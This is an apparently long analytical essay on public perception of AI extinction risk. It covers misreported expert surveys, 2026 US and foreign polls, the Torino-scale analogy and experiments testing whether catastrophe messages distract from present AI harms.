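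The shocks and kisses were imaginary, which is a reason for caution. In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) had people choose between lotteries with real electric shocks as outcomes. Participants weighted probabilities much as people had in earlier lottery studies. People usually give small probabilities somewhat too much weight, but this is very different from ignoring probability.

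Extinction may not fit the pattern either, because it is abstract. Although it is the worst outcome on the list, some people may feel less about it than about a painful cancer. If probability neglect applies, correcting an estimate from 10 percent to 1 percent will calm few people, while a graphic account of an engineered plague could frighten people at either figure. Worry at 1 percent doesn't by itself show neglect, though, because the same person might worry less at 0.01 percent.

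### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In early 2025 the public watched a small probability of disaster change almost daily. Astronomers had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024. They thought it was 40 to 90 metres across, big enough to devastate a city, and had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimate of that chance passed 1 percent in late January and peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February. Two days later it was below 0.3 percent, and by 24 February it was 0.004 percent.

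The estimated chance of a hit tripled and then fell to almost nothing, which is how such estimates normally behave, but to someone following the headlines it looked as if the astronomers had blundered. Suppose the first observations narrow the asteroid's possible positions on the day to a strip 100 times as wide as the Earth, with every position equally likely. If the Earth lies inside the strip, the chance of a hit is about 1 in 100. Better observations shrink the strip to 33 Earth widths. If the Earth is still inside, the chance is now about 1 in 33, or 3 percent, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. The next observations shrink the strip again, the Earth falls outside it, and the chance drops to almost nothing.

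The 3 percent estimate was not a mistake. If astronomers gave that figure for 100 asteroids, they should expect about 97 of the estimates to fall to zero eventually and three to rise to certainty. Few news reports have room for that explanation. Astronomers had prepared for this problem by adopting the Torino scale at a meeting in Turin in 1999. The scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the energy it would release.

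The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which covers a 1 percent or greater chance of a collision capable of localised destruction. It stayed there while the estimated chance of impact tripled, so readers who followed only the level saw no change. The asteroid Apophis had reached level 4 in 2004 with a slightly lower peak probability, 2.7 percent, because it is much larger. The official text for level 3 also says that new observations will most likely bring the object down to level 0, and that the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than a decade away. This explanation is perhaps more useful than the number, which means little to anyone who hasn't seen the scale before.

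In 2005, astronomers changed the heading for levels 2 to 4 of the Torino scale, which rates asteroid impact hazards, from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers". The scale did not stop many headline writers from calling the asteroid 2024 YR4 a "city killer".

A Torino scale for AI would lack most of what makes the asteroid scale work. Astronomers calculate an asteroid's impact probability from measured positions and the laws of motion, and independent teams at NASA and the European Space Agency reached similar figures. Estimates of AI risk have no comparable measurements behind them. When the AI researchers' median rises from 5 to 10 percent, the change may come from new evidence, a change of mood or a different question, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. Astronomers could also tell the public when better data would arrive and which way the estimate would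 probably go, but nobody can promise that the next survey of AI researchers will bring the estimate down to zero. AI companies and governments may also react to publicity about the risk, whereas publicity has no effect on an asteroid's path.

### "Half of AI researchers"

Harari and colleagues based their plane analogy in the *New York Times* on a 2022 survey about future AI risk. They wrote that it surveyed more than 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies," and that half of those asked saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI systems. People retelling this turned it into a claim about half of all AI researchers.

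The original numbers come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which was sent to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two major machine-learning conferences in 2021. Of these, 738 (17 percent) answered at least some of the questions. AI Impacts put the extinction questions only to random subsets of the 738. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 149 people answered the question about AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment, with a median answer of 5 percent. Another 162 answered the question about human inability to control AI causing the same outcome, with a median of 10 percent.

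So "half" was 81 of the 162 people who answered the narrower question, about loss of control. The essay's wording, "from future A.I. systems", is closer to the broader question, to which half the respondents answered 5 percent or more. A third question in the survey adds to the confusion. In response to it, 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, but they had been told to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists.

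The plane comparison also describes the respondents as the engineers who built the aircraft, which the survey doesn't support. The respondents had published conference papers, some were students, and they didn't have to work for a leading company to be selected. On Twitter, Harris also shortened the outcome, to a 10 percent chance that "EVERYONE DIES", over a picture of a crashed plane.

That last detail comes from Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, in which Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls the claim false and the survey unreliable. She credits the count of 81 to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Weiss-Blatt is right that describing 81 people as "half of all AI researchers" takes a good deal of explanation. But she makes too much of the small sample. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and 162 randomly chosen people give a margin of error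 of about eight percentage points. The 3,500 people who never replied are a bigger problem, because we can't calculate what they would have said.

Her complaint that the survey had not passed peer review is also out of date, because a journal published the combined results of the 2022 and 2023 surveys in October 2025. In the 2023 survey, 51 percent of the 661 people who answered the loss-of-control question gave a probability of at least 10 percent, as did 47 percent of those who answered the broader question. Harari and his co-authors had misdescribed their evidence, but "about half of those who answered" was still fairly accurate in a sample four times as large.

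Even careful researchers slip when they put such results into words. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says in its abstract that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave "at least" a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, but a later passage says "greater than" 10 percent. Many respondents will have answered exactly 10 percent, because people like round numbers, so the second version could greatly overstate the share. A median of 10 percent also means that at least half the respondents answered 10 percent or less, which is as true as the sentence in the *New York Times* but much less alarming.

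### One median in three sentences

In the main result from 2023, the 1,321 AI researchers who answered gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A journalist with less space might shorten this in any of three ways.

Gizmodo ran the headline "Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction." A reader would wrongly infer that the researchers agree on a figure, perhaps one they have calculated. She would also think the whole 5 percent refers to extinction, when the question they answered included disempowerment.

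*"The typical AI researcher sees a 1 in 20 chance that AI will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently powerless."* This sentence now describes the outcome correctly, but a hurried reader may remember that one researcher in 20 expects a disaster. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against misreading a 5 percent median this way. The misreading makes researchers sound much less worried than they are, since nearly half of those who answered put the chance at 10 percent or more.

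Readers could misunderstand the sentence "Just over half of AI researchers think it very unlikely that AI will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently powerless" in two ways. It is accurate on the IPCC's scale for the researchers who answered, since 53 percent of them gave a figure below 10 percent. But many readers would infer that most of the field has dismissed the danger, although a researcher who answered 9 percent counts towards that majority. Others would interpret "very unlikely" as the median volunteer in Illinois did, and conclude that even the less worried half of the field puts the chance at one in three.

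## Finding out what the public already believes

The 2009 panel believed that the public focused on radical outcomes and overlooked nearer problems, but its report cited no survey. By the autumn of 2026 there were many surveys, and their results seemed to differ widely. In American polls taken between 13 September and 13 October, 63, 73 and 33 percent of adults took the threat of AI wiping out humanity seriously.

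The results differed because the pollsters had asked different questions, not because opinion had swung that far in a month. Some asked how likely the outcome was, and others asked how much it concerned people, how important it was, or what the government should do. One person's answers can seem to conflict. A mother might think extinction very unlikely but be very concerned about it because of her children, care more about her rent, and support a law on AI because she is angry about deepfakes.

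### Likelihood and concern

Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's post. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent called it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Politico added these up and, as quoted by Common Dreams, wrote that 63 percent of Americans say AI could destroy humanity "one day".

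"Moderate risk" is hard to convert into a probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could reasonably call that a moderate risk, or even a significant one, because the outcome is so bad. "One day" also sets no deadline, so a person who expects extinction in the year 3000 could answer "almost certain".

The 73 percent comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Interviewers asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned, and 25 percent not so concerned or not concerned at all. The poll covered 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. This figure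 doesn't show how likely anyone thinks extinction is, because people can be concerned about things they consider improbable.

*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports on a poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos that asked about several possible consequences of the growth of AI. In the poll, 33 percent of adults saw a "high risk" of human extinction. The Pulse of NH, a New Hampshire outlet that reprinted the article, adds that Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October.

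| Poll | Question about | Headline figure | Strongest answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% | 37% almost certain or significant |
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | 38% very concerned |
| ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% | 33% high risk |

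Most of the difference between the headline figures comes from whether the pollster counted the middle answer. Each time, a third of adults or slightly more chose one of the strongest answers. The close match is probably partly luck, since "very concerned" and "high risk" mean different things and some people would choose one but not the other. But the headline figures don't show that fear of extinction halved in October, because the polls asked different questions.

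CBS News and YouGov asked about a much less severe outcome. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, in which most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. When the Quinnipiac University Poll made respondents choose between similar fears, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so.

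The 52 percent who fear human misuse of AI include people afraid of a thief who clones a voice and people afraid of a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. Their answer therefore doesn't show that they worry more about present harms than about catastrophe. It shows whom they fear, and a communicator who wants to know how much harm they expect has to ask separately.

### Extinction beside other harms

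The October poll is more useful for comparing fears because it used the same "high risk" answer for all of them. According to ABC News, 73 percent of adults saw a high risk that AI would hack into secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54 percent that economic inequality would grow. Extinction came well below all four, a month after the most widely publicised warnings about it to date.

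So Americans in 2026 don't fit the 2009 panel's picture of a public that overlooks nearer problems. But the ranking is about risk and doesn't show what people consider most important. AI agents had already hacked a company that summer, so even someone who agrees with Hubinger should think hacking is more likely than extinction. That person could still consider extinction by far the more important problem.

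Pollsters who ask about importance often let people call everything important. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm as highly important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A minister who can fund only one programme learns little from these answers, because respondents didn't have to give anything up. The answers do at least show that most people see no need to choose between controlling AI and protecting workers.

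Chapman University's annual survey of American fears ranks fears about AI alongside other fears. In April 2026, 51.9 percent of 1,221 adults were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics. That fear ranked third, behind corrupt officials, at 61.1 percent, and a new world war. AI's effect on the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7 percent. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, the source for these figures, correctly reports in its headline that AI has entered the top ten for the first time. But this was also the first year Chapman had asked these questions about AI, so nobody knows where the fears would have ranked in 2025.

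### What people want done

Support for halting AI depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing it for its benefits, 48 percent chose the pause and 31 percent chose to continue. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. In a CBS News/YouGov poll, very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

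All three results are compatible. Many people want AI companies to go more slowly, and a good number of them choose a pause when the only alternative is full speed. A campaigner for a pause can truthfully cite 48 percent, and an opponent can say just as truthfully that hardly anyone wants to stop. Both would mislead a listener who didn't know what other options respondents had.

Other policy questions leave out the drawbacks. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. Quinnipiac did mention a drawback when it asked about independent safety standards, and 86 percent supported them even if they slow development. But most of these people would probably welcome a slowdown, because 77 percent had chosen stopping or slowing down. A harder test would mention higher prices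 or China. Most people CBS News and YouGov interviewed thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and it isn't obvious how the country could do that while slowing down.

Answers about policy also don't show people's reasons. Someone may want a pause because she worries about extinction, her job or the new data centre outside her town. In the October poll, 72 percent opposed a new data centre in their community, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction.

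### Whom people trust

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 45 percent did not trust them at all, 29 percent did not trust them much, 21 percent had some trust in them, and 3 percent had a lot. Yet The Express Tribune reported that about half of the respondents to a Politico poll thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while only 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. These results are compatible because people can believe a warning is sincere without trusting the person who gives it to run an AI company.

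Far fewer members of the public therefore suspect that extinction warnings are a sales technique than one might expect from the commentary of that September. But both questions were about AI leaders, so the answers can't show how people would respond to a university scientist like Hinton, or to a junior employee who has just given up his shares.

Politicians are not much better placed to deliver the message. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and Labow puts President Trump's approval on AI at 31 percent. In the ABC poll two weeks later, 49 percent distrusted both parties. Again, the ten-point difference may be due more to the wording than to the time between the polls, since AP-NORC also let people say they trusted both parties equally.

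### Experts and the public

Pew's latest comparison of experts and the public is two years old. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States and had written or presented papers at at least one of 21 AI conferences.

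| View | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
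| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

The public and the experts disagree about jobs and benefits but agree about misinformation and bias, so a scientist discussing those last two with the public can start from that agreement. The public doesn't always expect more job losses than the experts do. Only 33 percent of the public expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 62 percent of the experts.

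Experts also disagreed with one another. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those in private business. Sixty-three percent of male experts expected AI to be good for the country, but only 36 percent of female experts did.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, measured likelihood separately from risk in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They wrote 71 short scenarios, from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat", and asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate 15 random scenarios each. The experts thought the scenarios were more likely than the public did, and also less risky and more beneficial. In judging a scenario overall, the experts gave its risks less weight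 relative to its benefits than the public did. The two groups agreed fairly closely about criminal use of AI and about medical diagnosis, but disagreed about AI deciding legal cases or making political decisions.

When the public rates AI as riskier than experts do, it doesn't necessarily expect more to happen. But many of the scenarios were positive, and experts' optimism about those could explain much of their higher average likelihood rating.

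An older study that covered only risks had a different result. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues had about 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters rate 18 risks, including biased systems, misinformation and the collapse of civilisation. The voters considered the risks both more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and wanted slower development. With only 120 experts, small differences on any single risk mean little, and the study predates the events that made AI agents front-page news.

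In the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts for 2050, by contrast, the public thought an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage was much less likely than the experts did. Perhaps people overestimate vague dangers and underestimate those with a specified death toll and date. Experts may also know more about how badly protected the world's infrastructure is. Either way, a scientist shouldn't assume that an audience's estimates are too high.

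AI researchers and the public were not obviously far apart on catastrophe in autumn 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4 percent of the AI researchers in October's Cybernews survey found it very plausible that a self-improving system might pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible. Most of them, like most of Quinnipiac's respondents, thought the main dangers lay in what people would do with AI. Nearly half (48.5 percent) expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The group was small, and we don't know how the researchers who ignored the invitation would have answered.

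### Outside the United States

An American poll is a poor guide to what other audiences believe. In Russia, the polling firm Russian Field and the magazine Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026 whether fears of AI escaping human control are justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18 percent called the fears definitely justified, 41 percent rather justified, and 31 percent exaggerated. The newspaper puts the total who called them justified at over 60 percent, but its figures add up to 59.

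Among Russians over 60, 68 percent called the fears justified, compared with 49 percent of those under 30. Americans showed the opposite pattern in October, when 65 percent of adults under 30 and 53 percent of those aged 40 or more said AI was bad for society. The two surveys asked different questions, and a young Russian may dislike AI for other reasons while thinking that warnings about losing control of it are exaggerated. But someone planning a campaign in both countries should at least not assume that young people need the least convincing.

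A country's wealth may also affect how its people see AI. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Kelley and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 people in eight countries. Worry and futuristic expectations were most common in the richer countries, such as Australia and the United States, while people in poorer ones, such as India and Nigeria, were more enthusiastic. The study predates ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed a great deal since.

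### Before and after September

The little evidence available suggests that public concern about AI's present harms did not fall after September's warnings. One might expect a fall if talk of catastrophe crowds out that concern. In late September, 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34 percent thought the opposite. The Quinnipiac University Poll describes this as little changed from its March poll.

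About two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to an Associated Press report that Common Dreams quoted. But the Associated Press published the poll on 16 September, eight days after Coxon resigned, so respondents had little or no time to react to him. The rise is better evidence about the effect of the preceding year's disputes over data centres.

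Concern about jobs had been growing for longer. In June 2026, 71 percent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2026, a period in which scientists and executives began to warn openly of extinction.

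These trends seem to count against the distraction hypothesis, but they can't refute it, because nobody knows what would have happened without the warnings. Suppose news of layoffs and hacking alone would have raised Quinnipiac's figure by five points between March and September, and talk of extinction lowered it by five. The poll would have shown no change even though crowding out had occurred. A fall wouldn't have proved crowding out either, because people might have got used to chatbots.

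There is also sampling error. If the March poll had about the same margin as September's 3.5 points, the margin for the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{3.5^2+3.5^2}\approx 4.9$$

points. Talk of extinction could have persuaded one American in 30 to stop worrying about AI's everyday harms, which would be some nine million adults, and the two polls would probably have missed it.

The question about daily life is also too broad to show a change in what people worry about. Someone who was thinking about fraud in March and rogue agents in September could answer "more harm than good" both times. To detect such a change, a pollster would need to ask about fraud by name, in the same words, in both months.

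Differences in wording make polls even harder to compare. In June, 71 percent told Pew there would be fewer jobs, and in October, 65 percent told ABC there was a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. A person who expects a slight decline would say yes to Pew and no to ABC, so the six-point gap may not show the drop in concern that the distraction hypothesis predicts after the warnings.

Worries about AI seem to go together. A CBS News poll found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. This is the opposite of what one would expect if each person had room for only one fear about AI, but it doesn't rule out one fear crowding out another. Anxious people may worry more about everything and still worry less about fraud on the day they read about extinction. Only randomized experiments can separate the effect of a message from differences in how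 much people already worry.

### What people have in mind

Most Americans do not think first of killer robots when they think of AI. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Twenty-nine percent named chatbots, 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and 7 percent mentioned images and videos.

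That question was about AI in general. People who first think of ChatGPT may well think of the Terminator once an interviewer mentions human survival. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who talked to the Associated Press about its September poll, brought up the film himself and said people relate to it. His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

How people picture an AI catastrophe affects what would reassure them. Someone who imagines an army of robots may relax on learning that today's AI has no body, but that wouldn't reassure someone who imagines an engineered plague. The 17 percent of Americans who call the destruction of humanity almost certain could have in mind anything from a machine revolt next year to a slow decline over centuries. Pollsters could find out by adding an open question about how people think it would happen.

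People's estimates of the probability may not be very firm either. They fell a long way in Karger and colleagues' experiment with "1 in X" answers, so they are partly a product of the question. That is a reason to test a message against people's own words and reasoning before relying on any percentage.

People can know about AI and still worry about it. Almost everyone in the Pew survey had heard of AI, and 48 percent had heard a lot, up from 26 percent in 2022. But only 18 percent were extremely or very confident in using chatbots. Evidence on whether knowledge reduces fear is mixed. Brauner and colleagues cite research by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, and work by Novozhilova and colleagues in which greater familiarity was associated with greater trust. In Chapman's survey, 46 percent of weekly users feared AI's effect on politics, compared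 with 55 percent of people who never use it. People who distrust AI may avoid it, so the gap doesn't show that using AI reduces fear. The 2009 panel wanted to educate people about what AI could do for them, but it is unclear whether that would make them worry less.

### From answers to behaviour

People's stated opinions of AI are a weak guide to how they use it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49 percent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024, although more adults expected AI to harm society than to help it. In an ABC poll in October, 57 percent said AI was bad for society, but 50 percent said it was good for them personally. People can fear AI and still use it without being hypocritical, because one person giving up ChatGPT would have no noticeable effect on the risk of extinction. Even someone terrified of superintelligence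 therefore has little reason to stop using a chatbot to write emails.

Voting would be a fairer test, since that is how citizens can affect what governments do. But a voter who wants slower AI may care more about prices or immigration, and about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, so they had no clear choice on that issue. To learn whether fear of AI influences votes, pollsters would have to ask people which issues decided their vote, without mentioning AI first, and then check whether candidates with different positions on AI gained or lost support.

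Worried people may also not act because they see nothing they can do. Theusch told the Associated Press, in a story published by the Los Angeles Times, that he didn't know where AI would end up, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

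## Testing whether catastrophe messages reduce concern about present harms

In 2024 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three randomized experiments on whether talk of extinction makes people care less about harms such as fraud or biased decisions. They concluded that it does not. Their evidence makes a large, immediate drop in concern about present harms unlikely, but it is weaker on smaller effects and on what happens when people have to choose between the two.

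### What the critics mean by distraction

The complaint is at least ten years old. Crawford and Calo (2016) wrote in *Nature* that fears about the future were distracting researchers from AI systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms. One example was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It mostly worked, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma put them at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared among the records of people needing further care that the program learned from. Imagining future catastrophes would not reveal this mistake, and Crawford and Calo wanted much more funding for research that would find such problems.

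In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023), Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender accused AI companies of using pseudoscience to direct regulators' attention to imaginary dangers, and urged the public not to fall for it. The real dangers they listed included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and software that helps employers underpay workers. Bender repeated the accusation to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

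Two more critics joined in that autumn. Three days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026) described Gebru's argument that stories about extinction can distract people from present harms and from the humans accountable for them. Gebru is the computer scientist who founded Hanna's institute. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, is more sympathetic to the warnings. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that a thousand other things worry him too, starting with jobs. He thinks that if the panic about AI becomes a panic about everyone dying, nobody will be able to talk about anything else.

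Crawford and Calo were mostly worried about researchers, Hanna and Bender mostly about regulators, and Mollick about the whole public conversation. None of them quite claims that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms such as biased hiring software. But their complaints would be much weaker if readers cared just as much as before, because politicians would still have to answer to those readers.

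Swoboda and colleagues present the distraction argument as a causal chain and question each link. For example, they ask why more investment in AI companies would stop anyone from dealing with present harms, even if talk of extinction did attract that investment. An experiment on individuals can test only whether such talk changes what people think.

The usual reply to critics who call catastrophe messages a distraction is that people can hold both concerns. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this reply. Some people go further and expect one concern to increase the other. Someone who learns that AI companies can't fully control their own systems has a new reason to distrust the software that sorts her job applications. The opposite effect is also plausible, because a rejected application may look trivial compared with the death of everybody.

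### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber developed the *finite pool of worry* theory, which holds that people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so when one threat worries them more, other threats worry them less. The theory predicts that catastrophe messages will distract people from present harms. In early support for the theory, Weber and the psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh each found that economic trouble in the 2008 recession had displaced concern about climate change. In Whitmarsh's data, this took the form of doubt that climate change was real or serious.

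COVID-19 provided a harder test because a frightening new threat arrived within weeks. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) asked the same 1,858 British residents the same questions about climate change in April 2019 and in June 2020, three months into a strict lockdown. Answers did not change significantly on three of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was. On the fourth, its seriousness "for you and your family", the average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had also become slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it.

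Evensen and colleagues then asked people to choose whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat. At the time, COVID-19 restrictions had kept most of them largely at home. For the future of the United Kingdom, 43 percent chose COVID-19 and 42 percent chose climate change. For the future of the world, 33 percent chose COVID-19 and 55 percent chose climate change.

The topics people discussed did change. In the year before the pandemic, 0.145 percent of British tweets with a recorded location contained the word "climate". From March to August 2020, the share was 0.064 percent, while 1.5 percent contained "covid".

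The surveys measured people's beliefs about climate change, but the theory is about anxiety. The fourteen months between them also included school strikes, Australian wildfires and a British commitment to net-zero emissions, any of which could have raised concern and hidden a drop caused by COVID-19. Evensen and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, since the pandemic affected everyone and only 3 percent of the sample reported that they or a relative had joined a youth climate strike. They also suggest that climate change may have become a permanent worry for many people since 2008. AI fraud may not yet be a worry of that kind.

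Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, asked about worry in the United States, Italy and China. As COVID-19 took up more of people's attention and worry, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. Worry about the two threats tended to go together, and not only because people thought the threats were related. Sisco and colleagues, who included Weber, an earlier supporter of the finite pool of worry hypothesis, concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

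A Norwegian study tests the mechanism more directly. In *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) used a panel of 7,998 people surveyed in January 2020, before the virus reached Norway, and again a year later. If worry about one threat reduces worry about another, the people most afraid of infection should have lost the most worry about the climate. The paper reports no correlation between loss of climate worry and fear of infection, whether for oneself or one's family.

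The main evidence on the other side comes from Twitter. Oleg Smirnov, a political scientist at Stony Brook University, compared climate tweets from 2020 and 2021 with those from 2019 and interpreted the results as evidence of a finite pool of worry, according to TBR News Media's *COVID woes reduced the level of climate change concerns*. But the number of tweets measures attention, which both theories predict would fall. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* provides stronger evidence. It used software that counts emotional words and found a decline in fear and anxiety across nearly 24 million posts about climate change from 2018 to 2022. The people who tweeted about climate may have been calmer than before, or the anxious ones may have switched to tweeting about the virus. Surveying the same people repeatedly can distinguish between these explanations, so the British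 and Norwegian panels deserve more weight.

This evidence counts against the version of the distraction hypothesis in which people stop caring, but it supports Mollick's version fairly well. He said that existential risk was stealing the attention, and attention does seem to have shifted in 2020. Whether that matters depends on how long people can be distracted from a problem before they begin to care less about it, which a survey taken a few months into a pandemic can't show.

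AI catastrophe is also an unusual case for the theory because biased software and a rogue superintelligence are both AI, whereas a virus and a warming planet are separate threats. If fear spreads from one thing to similar things, as some psychologists think, it should spread more easily between two AI threats. But someone who thinks of "the problem with AI" as a single thing might start to see that problem as superintelligence instead of bias.

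### Three experiments with headlines

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They preregistered all three studies, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice.

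Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another saw five about AI's immediate dangers, and a third saw five about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the writing quality similar across topics, Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

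Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure *capability*. They later realised that it mixed up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood* (how likely the problem was to happen within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did), each from 1 to 10. Study 3 used all three measures.

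The existential headlines raised concern about catastrophe. Ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks rose by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, both on the five-point scale. The effect is modest, but it shows that people took in what they had read. On a ten-point version of the same question in Study 3, ratings rose by 0.31, with weaker statistical support.

The effects of the same headlines on ratings of *immediate* risks are what matter for the distraction hypothesis.

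| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
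| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

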